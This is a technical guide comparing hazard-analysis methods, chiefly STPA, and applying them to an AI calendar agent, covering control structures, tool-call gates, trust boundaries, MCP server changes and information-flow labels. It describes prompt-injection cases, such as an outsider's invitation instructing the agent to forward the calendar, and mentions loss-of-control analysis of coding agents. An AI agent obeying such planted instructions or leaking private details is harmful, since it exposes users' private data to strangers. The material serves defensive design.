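| STPA | The control action `send_email` | Sending is unsafe if the text includes details that the recipient has no right to see; not sending is unsafe if the meeting has moved | How an attacker would word and deliver the planted invitation |

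A good analyst could find the disclosure with FMEA, STPA or STRIDE. An FMEA analyst can treat the model as a part and list "writes private details into a notification" as a failure mode. But someone must first decide that notifications must not contain such details, and FMEA has no step for this, whereas STPA begins with it. A STRIDE analyst can read "information disclosure" broadly enough to include accidents, but STRIDE analysts usually look for an attacker, which does not encourage that reading.

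In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst looks for causes. The medical appointment and the meeting with Bob are in the same context, nothing marks the appointment as private, and nobody checks the email before it is sent. The third step also reveals a conflict between protecting the user's privacy and telling Bob about the new time. An analyst who looked only for disclosures might recommend blocking all email after the agent has read the calendar, which would protect the user's privacy but keep Bob from hearing about the change.

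### HAZOP and STPA on a fertiliser plant

The strongest published evidence on whether the choice of method matters is a 2022 comparison of HAZOP and STPA by Kamran Jamal and colleagues, whose results Leveson describes in her 2026 article. The comparison covered a system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team had analysed the system before the plant opened. The team's facilitators had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, procedures and interlocks (devices that block unsafe operations).

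The plant later had a costly incident involving a hydrogen fire, after which a separate team applied STPA to the same system. Both teams included people with more than ten years' experience with their method. The STPA team knew nothing about the incident and could use only information that had existed before the plant began operating.

The HAZOP team had not identified the need to cut off the seal gas supply when the methanator, a reactor that converts leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically. The missing cutoff contributed to the fire. Only the STPA results had included the causes and corrective actions that came to light after the incident.

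Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves. STPA also found problems that the HAZOP had not adequately considered, including missing logic in automatic controllers, missing feedback and conflicting commands. For example, an operator might open a valve by hand just as an automatic trip occurred downstream. In another example, an automatic trip works in all but one case, and the exception confuses operators who have learned to rely on it. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. Its members also knew the plant less well, although they could ask questions as they arose.

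These results are encouraging for agents, which also combine automatic control, human approval and incomplete feedback. However, the STPA team began work after an incident that the HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on that incident. No one can count the accidents that the 436 actions prevented. The comparison covers one plant and involves no language model or attacker. Those reporting it also have an interest in the outcome, since Leveson created STPA and Jamal's co-authors appear to include John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with her.

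Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist. She considers many of the other comparisons unfair to STPA because they compared HAZOP experts with people new to STPA. Some material is biased in STPA's favor. For example, teaching slides by Thomas (2020) compare STPA with HAZOP, fault trees and FMEA on a cooling system, but the STPA results were selected to show the key differences. The slides are useful for learning how the methods work, but not for determining which one finds more problems.

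### Comparisons on software and machine learning

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment on software in 2014. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven, and each group applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA, using a different system for each method. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

| Result (mean) | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
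|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the safety requirements reported | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and covered the most types. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share of all correct answers that a method finds. They instead divided by everything the groups reported with any method, and the three shares add up to 100%. The figures therefore show how much each method contributed to the students' output, but do not account for requirements that all three missed. The students using STPA needed nearly all of the two-hour session.

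Direct comparisons on machine-learning systems are rare. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image model. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate such models. They analysed the preparation of training data, the integration of the model into a product, and a filmmaker's use of the product. Across these three stages, they identified 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA.

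The equal totals are a coincidence, but the findings did overlap. Both methods revealed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA also identified problems between teams. The team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters, or the product team might never see the results from the filter that checks finished images. FMEA covered the steps of a process especially thoroughly.

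STPA's advantage is much smaller in this study than at the fertiliser plant, but this study is also a weaker test. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could carry over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they had no later accident to check the findings against. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes FMEA and STPA as complementary, which fits these results better than a ranking does. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls STPA "arguably more effective" than a HAZOP-based method for complex systems of this kind, but that is a judgement about how well the method suits them.

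A better test would compare the causes each method identified with the hazards that occurred over a system's life, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests. The paper also extends STPA to systems that change themselves while running, by adding a step in which analysts classify the changes. This is close to what an agent with changing tools requires. The argument that the extension is at least as effective as ordinary STPA is that it keeps all the original steps. Whether it is more effective is still an open question.

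### Where numbers help

Leveson's objection to guessed likelihoods carries less weight where good data on attacks exist. In quantitative risk modelling, analysts break a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates with the size of the harm. Carlucci and colleagues cite cyber misuse as a case where this is feasible. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, provides the steps, and decades of threat intelligence help analysts estimate the numbers. A simple model for the calendar agent might be:

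expected leaks per year = planted invitations per year × share that the agent obeys × share of those that the safeguards miss

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent obeys 5% of 1,000 invitations a year and that the safeguards miss 10% of the resulting leaks. The model then predicts five leaks a year. If the team knows only that the agent obeys between 2% and 20% of the invitations and that the safeguards miss between 5% and 50% of the resulting leaks, the prediction ranges from one leak a year to 100. A Monte Carlo simulation draws values from such ranges thousands of times and counts how often each result occurs.

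Even a numerical estimate with a wide range can be useful. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that numbers help people compare scenarios, find the steps that most need protection and correct the model as incidents occur. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. Attacks are harder to quantify because attackers learn from failed attempts, so a model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the risk that one eventually succeeds.

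Touzet and colleagues insist that estimates be based on a causal scenario, so quantitative modelling supplements a method such as STPA or STRIDE. For some losses, the necessary numbers are not available. Carlucci and colleagues rejected quantitative modelling for loss of control over agents inside an AI company because they found no established way to break the problem into measurable steps, no past catastrophe to calculate a rate from, and only immature tests of how models tend to behave.

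### The cost of STPA

FMEA is often enough for a single part with a clear specification, such as the database behind `list_events` or a program that removes private fields from an email. The resulting list of failure modes is easy to turn into tests. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the people who run a process can do the FMEA themselves, whereas STPA needs someone who understands how the whole system fits together.

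Studies differ on whether STPA takes longer than other methods. The students took about a quarter longer with STPA than with FMEA, but Rismani and colleagues needed 10 to 12 hours for either method at each stage. At the fertiliser plant, STPA took less than half as long as HAZOP. Much of the difference probably comes from the analysts' experience and the size of the system. Hong and colleagues report that STPA is too slow to keep pace with most software teams, and that developers often lack the expertise to use it.

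As a solution, the researchers propose having a language model do part of the work. They tried this when analyzing an application that recommends walking trails. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, helped them identify 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, the model then merged the hazards into 50, and the researchers explored three of those further.

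The number of hazards an analysis lists is a poor measure of its quality. One of the 50 hazards listed was that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard" for monitoring. By the STPA handbook's definition, that is a missing control rather than a hazard, because a trail application can be safe without one. A language model can easily produce such entries, but a person still has to recognise and remove them.

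The tool can also introduce hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard analysis tool that uses a language model. One hazard is that someone steers the analysis by tampering with the system description. Another is that the tool emails a report with unresolved errors. An analyst who gives a model outside documents about a tool server faces the same trust boundary as the user of the calendar agent.

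### Matching the method to the system

For an agent with several tools and changing trust boundaries, the best starting point is STPA, with STRIDE applied wherever data or commands cross a boundary. STPA covers losses that can occur without an attacker, and STRIDE adds knowledge of attacks. This recommendation is based more on how well the methods fit the system than on trials with agents. Other situations require less work or a different combination.

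| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One part with a clear specification, such as a mail filter | FMEA | The part's failures are easy to list and test |
| A known accident that several safeguards should prevent | Fault tree, or a bow-tie diagram for explaining the safeguards to managers | Both show which combinations of events defeat the safeguards; dependence between safeguards needs a separate check |
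| A stable process with well-defined flows, such as a chemical plant | HAZOP, with STPA for the software and the operators | HAZOP covers deviations in the process, and STPA covers commands and feedback |
| A written plan with no design yet | STECA, then STPA | Missing responsibilities are cheapest to correct at this stage |
| A conventional web application facing outside attackers | STRIDE | Its data flows and boundaries are fairly stable |
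| The calendar agent with the room-booking server | STPA, with STRIDE at each trust boundary | Private details can leak with or without an attacker |
| An agent in long use, where approval has become routine | FRAM, then an update of the STPA | People's working habits may have weakened controls that still exist on paper |
| A frequent attack with good data on attempts and outcomes | Quantitative modelling of scenarios from STRIDE or STPA | The data can show which safeguard would reduce losses most |
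| A small team with little time | STPA limited to control actions that send data out or make changes that are hard to undo | These actions can cause the worst losses, and the team can extend the analysis later |

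## Defining losses and hazards and drawing the control structure

The first two steps of STPA establish which outcomes count as harm and who can prevent them. The published case of the calendar agent is good for practice because it involves no attacker and each step looks reasonable by itself. In the conversation that Doshi and colleagues present, a calendar event called "STD treatment appointment" clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting, and the user replies, "Yes, sure." The agent's email to colleagues about the move then reveals details of the appointment.

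The user had agreed only to a new time. Doshi and colleagues argue that having a second language model check outgoing mail for sensitive details isn't enough. Someone has to foresee this kind of leak before installing the check. The second model may also fail to infer from an event's title that the event is sensitive, or it may block harmless mail. Doshi and colleagues instead start their analysis from the people the agent could harm.

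### From stakeholders to losses

The analyst lists the direct stakeholders, who use the system, and the indirect ones, whom it affects, and asks what each of them values. Turning a value round gives a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value timely communication, so hearing late about a change is a loss too. Doshi and colleagues also warn that the agent could overwrite or delete important events, which gives a third loss. They don't number their losses, but numbers make it possible to trace every later finding back to the harm it concerns:

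- L-1: Private information reaches someone who is not entitled to it.
- L-2: Attendees miss a meeting or are misinformed about it.
- L-3: The user's records change against the user's wish.

None of these losses mentions the model, the email tool or an attacker. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep components and causes out of the losses. If L-1 read "the model leaks private information", the analysis would miss a leak through the room-booking server, which is just as bad for the user. They also ask analysts to record any loss they choose to exclude. If a team excludes the cost of running the model, for example, a later reviewer should be able to see that the omission was deliberate.

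### From losses to hazards

A hazard in STPA has three parts: the system, an unsafe condition, and a link to the losses that could follow. With the calendar application as the system, the hazards are:

- H-1: A message to a non-attendee contains private event details. [L-1]
- H-2: An event has changed and nobody has told one of its attendees. [L-2]
- H-3: Text from a source without authority decides a tool call. [L-1, L-3]

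Whether someone is a non-attendee depends on the event. Bob attends the meeting but not the medical appointment, so he may receive the meeting's new time but not the appointment's title.

H-2 needs a time limit. A hazard has to be a state that the system never needs to be in, but every calendar change briefly puts the system in H-2 between the update and the email. Someone has to decide how long that gap can last before it counts as a hazard. The examples in the STPA handbook write "TBD" where such a figure is missing, which at least records that it is still undecided.

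H-3 is the most debatable of the three hazards, since a planted instruction could be treated as only a cause of H-1, and causes belong in the fourth step. It belongs among the hazards because the application can be in a state that its owner would never want even when no harm results. For example, a stranger's invitation might make the agent move a meeting to a time that happens to suit everyone, but the stranger could have asked for something else. The stranger's request is part of the worst-case surroundings, like the wind at a nuclear plant.

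Checking the hazard list against known failures can reveal gaps. If `update_event` times out and the agent emails everyone the new time anyway, the attendees are misinformed even though the event hasn't changed. The simplest fix is to read H-2 as covering any difference between the calendar and what its attendees have been told. If the model moves the wrong meeting by mistake, with no outside text involved, L-3 occurs without H-3. A full analysis would add a hazard for this case. The example omits it because three hazards are enough to demonstrate the method, but the omission should be recorded with any excluded losses.

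STPA allows such corrections because analysts can revise the hazards at any later step. However, adding hazards freely is not a solution, and Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping them once there are more than about seven to ten.

An analyst who recorded failures as hazards for the calendar agent might list "the content filter fails" or "the model hallucinates an attendee". Both are possible causes of H-1, but a list of such failures would miss the medical appointment case, where there was no filter and the model invented nothing. "The agent sends an unsafe email" is also a weak entry because it doesn't define "unsafe". Once a hazard is specific, the analyst can negate it to get a constraint, and the constraints later become limits that software can enforce.

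### Where to draw the system boundary

The hazards refer to "the system", so the analyst must decide what belongs to it. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. For a company that builds the calendar agent on somebody else's model, those parts are the standing instructions, the harness, the three tools, the screen where the user approves a change, and the rules about which tool servers anyone may connect. Bob's inbox and whatever he does with the email after reading it are outside the system.

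The room-booking server is only partly inside the system boundary. Its operator writes the code, so the program is outside, but the company can decide whether to permit the connection and what to send over it. Connecting the server also changes whom the agent has to trust, and that change needs a separate record. The model is also partly inside, because the company can choose the model and its instructions but has no say in the training.

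Analysts can reasonably choose boundaries of very different sizes. In their study of a coding agent used inside an AI company, Carlucci and colleagues put the boundary around the whole organisation. They included only losses to the company and treated society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder, because mixing the two levels would have made the analysis too diffuse to yield requirements. As a result, harm to outsiders appears only where it is also a loss to the company. For the calendar agent, a boundary around the user's interests alone would have excluded L-2, because the people who miss the meeting are mostly people other than the user.

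### Drawing the control structure

Doshi and colleagues do not provide a control diagram, so the analyst has to construct one. They argue that something independent of the agent should enforce the limits on its behaviour, and they envision a mechanism that intercepts each tool call and evaluates it before it runs. This mechanism is an important part of the control diagram and is called the tool-call gate below.

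Leveson and Thomas build the diagram from responsibilities. The analyst gives each controller part of the work of preventing the hazards, then identifies the commands it needs, the information required to choose among them, and the feedback that would supply that information. For example, an airliner's automatic braking unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the speed of the wheels to detect one. The gate has to stop private details from reaching non-attendees, so it needs to identify who attends each event and which event a phrase in an email came from. The calendar can supply the attendees, but none of the three tools supplies the origin of a phrase, so the analyst finds this gap before finishing the diagram.

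It also helps to start with few boxes. The handbook groups two or three pilots as one flight crew, and "administrator" here likewise includes the developer who writes the standing instructions. The developer and administrator can be given separate boxes later if their duties conflict.

| Controller | Control action | What it acts on | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Write the standing instructions | Agent | Logs of past sessions |
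| Administrator | Set which calls run, stop or wait for approval | Tool-call gate | Record of calls allowed, blocked and held |
| Administrator | Permit or ban a tool server | Tool servers | The list of tools that each server offers |
| User | Make a request; accept or reject a proposal | Agent | Proposals, questions and reports |
| User | Approve or refuse a call that is waiting | Tool-call gate | The call, with its recipient and full text |
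| User | Connect or disconnect the room-booking server | Tool servers | Confirmation and the list of new tools |
| User | Edit the calendar by hand | Calendar | The calendar on the screen |
| Agent | Request `list_events`, `update_event`, `send_email` or a room booking | Tool-call gate | The result, or a notice that the gate blocked the call |
| Tool-call gate | Run the call or withhold it | Tools and tool servers | Event details, booking confirmations, reports of success or error |
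| Tools | Change an event; send a message | Calendar and outgoing mail | The stored event; a notice that mail bounced |
| Tool servers | Reserve a room | The building's booking system | Confirmation or refusal |

The table describes the channels that exist or that the designers intend to build, whether or not anyone uses them well. For example, the user may approve a waiting call without reading it, and the agent may ignore its standing instructions. In the next two steps, the analyst works out when such behavior would be dangerous.

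The recipients have no row because they control nothing in the application and it has no authority over them. The email to Bob gives him information, which he can ignore. In a control diagram, commands point down, feedback points up, and information like this runs sideways. Bob's answer also runs sideways, but none of the agent's three tools reads email. This is a flaw, because the published description says the agent may negotiate over email. If Bob replies that he can't make three o'clock, his reply goes to the user's inbox, and the agent doesn't receive it unless someone passes it on.

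### Data flows that look like control

A control structure distinguishes commands from feedback, so its arrows cannot simply be copied from the data-flow diagram that security engineers usually have already. That diagram shows both the output of `list_events` and a call to `send_email` as data flows. In a control structure, the output is feedback and the call is a command, and the analyst will ask different questions about each. Leveson and Thomas separate the two by purpose and authority. For example, air traffic controllers command pilots. A pilot who declares an emergency makes the controllers respond but has no authority over them, so the declaration is feedback.

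They also reassure beginners that a wrong arrow rarely does much damage to the analysis. For example, an analyst who draws a command as feedback won't consider what happens when the command is missing, but will find the same problem in the fourth step, when considering missing feedback.

The control structure needs more care when an agent reads text from strangers. Suppose someone outside the company sends an invitation whose description tells the agent to forward the week's calendar. The design gives the sender no authority, so the sender is not a controller, even though they have a purpose and may well get the agent to act. Drawing a command arrow from the sender to the agent would make a defect look like an intended part of the design. Drawing a sideways arrow from the sender into the calendar, and ordinary feedback from there to the agent through `list_events`, keeps the defect visible.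 H-3 is then the state in which the agent has started to treat information as a command.

### Controller, controlled process or both

The agent appears in the table as a controller in one row and as the thing acted on in two others. Automated systems normally have both roles. An aircraft's flight computer, for example, commands the brakes and takes commands from the crew. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dual role for AI, which people train, restrict and monitor, and which makes its own decisions about something else. In the coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues, the human engineer also has both roles, directing the agent while answering to the company's safety and security staff.

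The analysis needs to treat the model as both a controlled process and a controller. An analyst who treats it only as a controlled process will ask whether its training and instructions are adequate, but will never examine each of its tool calls to see when that call is dangerous. If the model is treated only as a controller, nobody asks who is supposed to constrain it and what they can see.

The role can also depend on an organisation's rules. If a hospital lets doctors disregard an automated alarm, the alarm is feedback to the doctor. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm system controls part of the doctor's work. Similarly, if the company told its staff to accept whatever times the calendar agent sets, the email to Bob would become a control action and Bob would need a row in the table, even with no change to the agent's code.

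How finely to divide the application is a matter of judgement. Treating the model and its harness as one box, "the agent", is enough for H-1 to H-3. The gate needs a separate box because it is useful only if nothing the model writes can override it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* divides its own hazard analysis tool more finely, treating the language model, the layer that validates its output, the program that collects votes from repeated runs, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call as separate controllers.

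### PHASE and later adaptations of STPA

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), the source of the hospital alarm example, is the fullest attempt to find out whether STPA needs changing for AI. It applies the STPA handbook to three systems, chosen to differ in the kind of model and in what people do with it, and turns the lessons into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The insulin system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions work best.

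| System | Kind of model | Part played by people | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, in the Netherlands | Linear regression | A clinician makes the final decision | Death or injury; the physician's reputation; the patient's privacy |
| Insulin dosing by an artificial pancreas, in Canada | Reinforcement learning | Nobody approves each dose | Death or injury; comfort and autonomy; money |
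| Making storyboards for videos | Text-to-image generation | An artist uses the model as a tool | Creativity; diversity; accessibility; reputation |

The four steps still worked, but some of their content had to change. Engineers agree that a crash is a loss but agree much less about whether a narrower range of images is one, so analysts using PHASE identify losses from published lists of algorithmic harms, regulations and the affected communities. Boundaries were also harder to draw, because developers choose a model's architecture and data but do not control what it learns. A boundary around the model alone therefore contains something that nobody inside it fully controls. Rismani and colleagues instead drew three boundaries for each system, around activities such as collecting data, developing the model and using the product, and produced nine diagrams in total.

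They claim the result has four benefits. Analysts can find system-level hazards, including ones that build up from several small problems. They can account for social causes, such as a reviewer having too little time before a launch. They can also trace a harm to the people able to prevent it and keep watching for new hazards as the system changes.

The case studies support the first three reasonably well. In the storyboard case, the diagram showed that the people who build a model may have no feedback path to those who assembled its data. The fourth rests mainly on the observation that a diagram has places to record a change, but somebody still has to notice the change and redraw the diagram. One author carried out the analyses and the other two reviewed them. The pilot test of the guideline involved four graduate students, and none of the three systems was an agent.

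Some of the hazards also come close to the mistake that the handbook warns about. One is that the system produces a model or output that "does not meet performance requirements", which is a deviation from a specification. The sepsis warning could meet every accuracy requirement and still contribute to a baby's death if doctors misunderstand the alarm. Another hazard is that the clinician misdiagnoses the patient, which describes an error by one person in the system more than the state of the system.

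Later papers differ on how much STPA must be adapted for AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps for control policies that a neural network has learned. Barrett and colleagues keep the steps and add AI-specific prompts for working out how control could be lost, although so far only for a simple arrangement that excludes multiple AI agents and mixed human and AI controllers. Carlucci and colleagues applied ordinary STPA to their coding agent and report that it needed little adaptation. The level of detail probably explains much of the difference. Carlucci and colleagues drew three controllers and a codebase, with the agent as a single box, and at that level an AI agent looks much like any other subordinate that takes instructions and reports back. They also expect that other analysts with the same sources would draw a different structure, so a reviewer should ask for the reasons behind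 a diagram as well as the diagram itself.

### People left out of the diagram

Analysts draw the people they know about, usually those who build or run the system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested what outsiders would add. They studied Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules and advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible. The researchers drew a first map, mostly from Avola's entry in the city's public register of algorithms, and asked six people to correct it: two municipal employees, two ombudsman staff members (who mediate between citizens and the city), and two people from civil society organisations.

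Each group added the parts it knew to the map. The municipal employees added the politicians who commission the system and receive its risk assessments. The civil society staff added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. The ombudsman staff contributed least, and one of them said their work was a completely different way of thinking. Another pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

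The researchers used the corrected map for a full STPA and found hazards that the register alone would not have revealed. For example, the city may handle complaints one at a time without ever adding them up, so nobody would see that the same error keeps recurring or ask the developer to fix it. The outsiders were only partly responsible for these findings, because part of the evidence came from an internal impact assessment, which acknowledged that errors occur but called them too marginal to quantify. No welfare claimants took part, and the researchers themselves merged the six maps into one.

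The same exercise is easy for the calendar agent, and it changes the diagram. Bob learns that the user has a medical appointment, and he is the first person in a position to notice H-1. The user may never see the email, and the administrator's logs show a successful call. But no path leads from Bob to anyone who could change the gate's rules. He can tell the user, though he may find it awkward, and the administrator will hear of it only if the user passes on the embarrassing news. Giving recipients a way to report misdirected details would take little effort, but an analyst who had drawn only the user, the agent and the tools would have had no reason to think of it.

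## Recording trust boundaries that change during operation

A control structure shows who can command whom, but only at one moment. The calendar agent begins a session with the user's request and the company's data, and a few seconds later its context may also include a stranger's words. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, argue that an agent's trust boundaries depend on what the model does at runtime. They also report that threat models soon go out of date as developers add tools, change prompts and attach memory. Their remedy is a scanner that shows which new threats each code change introduces, but it doesn't detect what enters a session that is already running.

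An analyst can record those later changes as *trust states*, each being the set of trust boundaries in force at a given moment. The term isn't standard, but the concept fits easily into STPA. An airliner's braking unit needs information about whether the aircraft has landed, and the calendar agent's tool-call gate similarly needs information about whose text may have shaped the call it is checking.

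### Events that move a boundary

The trust boundary most often changes when an agent reads outside text, as the calendar agent does whenever `list_events` returns an outsider's invitation. A user who deals with clients or suppliers will nearly always have such an invitation in the calendar, so the boundary changes at the first tool call.

Connecting a tool server adds a source of text, since the server's tool descriptions and replies enter the context, and a recipient of data, since whatever the agent writes in a booking request goes to the server's operator. The server may change after it is connected. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had made at least one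 such change without changing any identifier. Many of these silent changes were rewritten descriptions, which may be harmless, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a review at installation may soon be out of date. However, Kraishan's scan of the code of 14,353 servers found no tool description with plainly worded hidden instructions for the model. The scan could have missed disguised instructions, but the evidence suggests that changes are common and crude attacks of this kind are rare.

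Users may never learn of a change. The specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends, but does not require, that servers notify clients when their list of tools changes, if they have declared the relevant capability. *MCP-38 (2026)*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that current clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. Comparing definitions would not reveal every change. *ProbeID (2026)* repeated the same test requests to tools over more than two months and found a tool whose behaviour had changed although its recorded version had not. The analyst should therefore treat the passage of time as an event too, and set a date for rechecking the server.

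Delegating work to another agent moves the trust boundary both for the messages that come back and for the authority passed on. Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review*, describes a customer service system with four agents. The agent that talks to customers is the most exposed and the one that moves money is the most powerful, yet ordinary messages connect them. Schneider advises trusting another agent no more than the least trustworthy input it has read. If Bob's scheduling agent answered the calendar agent, its message would deserve no more trust than the least trustworthy email it had read, even though Bob is a colleague. For authority, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, require that an agent receiving delegated work be at least as restricted as the agent that delegates it, and let it use only the tools that both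 may use.

A trust boundary changes when a later session reads what an earlier one stored in memory. In Schneider's example, a summary that an agent writes for one user on Tuesday becomes context for another user on Friday.

Trust boundaries change when someone grants a permission, and also when nobody withdraws one that is no longer needed. A user might connect the room-booking server for one conference and leave it connected for a year. No log entry shows when the permission stopped being needed. Chen and colleagues found that none of ten agent security benchmarks tests whether a permission can be revoked. *ClawMMU (2026)*, a design for protecting agents' memory, also deals with the problem that restoring a saved copy of an agent can bring back old state, including things revoked since the copy was made.

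### Testing the list of seven boundaries

Analysts can use the seven boundaries that Chen and colleagues identify as a checklist, looking for an event that could move each one.

| Boundary | In the calendar agent | An event that moves it |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Requests and approvals | The user chooses "always allow" for `send_email` |
| Outside content and agent | Titles and descriptions of events | The agent reads an outsider's invitation |
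| Planning and execution | The tool-call gate | The administrator lets more calls run without approval |
| Agent and tool | The three tools and the room-booking server | The server adds a tool or changes a description |
| Running program and host computer | The machine that runs the harness | Someone installs the server's software on that machine |
| Memory and future sessions | Notes the agent keeps and events it has edited | A new session reads an old note |
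| Supply chain and organisation | The model's supplier and the server's operator | The operator moves the server to another host |

The list has at least three gaps. It has no boundary between agents, although Chen and colleagues name abuse of delegation among agents as one of their nine kinds of failure. Truong-Le and colleagues include an agent-to-agent boundary, and Schneider assigns one of five "threat zones" to messages between agents. An analyst could treat another agent as a tool, although tools do not usually pass authority on to other tools.

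The people who run the agent are also missing. When Chen and colleagues count the papers that study each boundary, they use different names from those in their list. One of these names refers to the boundary between an organisation and its operators, which only three of their 50 papers cover. For the calendar agent, the administrator grants and withdraws permissions at this boundary.

The calendar agent exposes another gap in the list, which has a boundary for incoming content but none for information going out to a person, even though H-1 depends on that flow. When the agent calls `send_email` to write to Bob, the email crosses the boundary between agent and tool. The company owns and trusts that tool, but Bob may not be allowed to read the text. Adding boundaries between agent and agent, organisation and operator, and agent and recipient brings the total to ten. Another application may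 need more, so the analyst should also ask the people who build and use the system what the checklist has missed.

### From events to trust states

With the checklist in hand, the analyst can work out the states in four steps:

1. List every event that changes who can put text into the context, who can receive data from it, or what the agent may do.
2. Write down the effect of each event, and merge events that have the same effect.
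3. Name the resulting states and the events that lead from one to another, including any way back.
4. Add the trust state to the process model of every controller whose decisions depend on it, and draw the feedback that will keep that controller informed.

For the calendar agent, three states are enough to show the method.

| State | When it begins | Who can put text into the context | Who can receive data |
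|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | The session starts, with user and in-house data only | The developer, the user and colleagues | Anyone the agent emails |
| T1 | The agent reads an invitation written by an outsider | The same people and the outsider | The same people |
| T2 | The user connects the outside room-booking server | The same people as in T0, the server's operator and any outsider whose invitation the agent has read | The same people and the server's operator |

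The agent can enter T2 from either T0 or T1. H-1 can occur in all three states, including T0, because the email that revealed the medical appointment did not require an outsider or a tool server.

The fourth step changes the control structure. The gate needs the trust state because a call that is harmless in T0 may be caused by an attacker in T1. The user needs it when approving a call, since a draft email should be checked more carefully once a stranger could have influenced it. The administrator has to know which servers users have connected, and when those servers change.

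The harness is the natural source of this feedback because it assembles the context and can track where each piece came from. The model is a poor source because a planted instruction could lead it to report that it had read only in-house data. *Kairos (2026)*, a system that checks agents' actions from outside, follows the same principle. Only incoming data, not anything the agent writes, can add to its record of what the agent could legitimately know.

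### The arithmetic of labels

The harness needs a *label* on each piece of data to work out which state a session is in. An integrity label records how trustworthy the source is, and a confidentiality label records who may see the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies rules that computer scientists developed in the 1970s to agents. Under these rules, anything made from several inputs takes the lowest integrity and the strictest confidentiality among them.

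Suppose that text from the user has integrity 2, in-house data has 1 and outside text has 0. The numbers give only an order, so 2 does not mean twice as trustworthy as 1. The developer's instructions can also count as 2. The integrity of a context is the minimum over its inputs:

T0: min(2, 1) = 1

T1: min(2, 1, 0) = 0

T2 also has integrity 0, because the server's tool descriptions enter the context as soon as the user connects it. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which is reasonable for tools that a company writes itself but would be a mistake here. The server also can't establish trust by labelling itself, because under the MCP specification clients should not trust what a tool declares about its own behaviour unless the server is already trusted. T1 and T2 therefore have the same integrity and differ in where data can go.

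The 1 in T0 contains an assumption that the analysis should record. Colleagues can also write event descriptions, even though they have no authority over the user's agent. If the gate lets calls run at integrity 1, the company is trusting its own staff not to plant instructions. A company that doubts this would have to require integrity 2, and the context falls below 2 at the first call to `list_events`.

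Confidentiality works in the opposite direction. If public data counts as 0, in-house data as 1 and data private to the user as 2, a context that holds a meeting and a medical appointment has confidentiality max(1, 2) = 2. A single number can't express that Bob may know about the meeting but not the appointment, so Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list the permitted readers. Combining two pieces of data leaves only the readers that both lists share:

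{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}

This agrees with Doshi and colleagues' calendar specification, in which derived information inherits privacy constraints at least as strict as those of its sources. But if the gate applies this label to every email written from the context, Bob can't receive the new time either, so preventing H-1 again causes H-2.

### Why labels only get worse

Adding an input can never improve a label. If the new input has integrity *x*, the combined integrity min(*i*, *x*) is no higher than *i*, and the maximum confidentiality can't fall when an input is added. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for labels that combine a trust level with a set of readers, and also prove that a label stops changing after finitely many steps. With three levels of integrity and three of confidentiality, a context can worsen at most four times. The order of reading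 doesn't affect the final label. Integrity would stay at 0 after one outsider's invitation, even if a thousand trustworthy documents were added.

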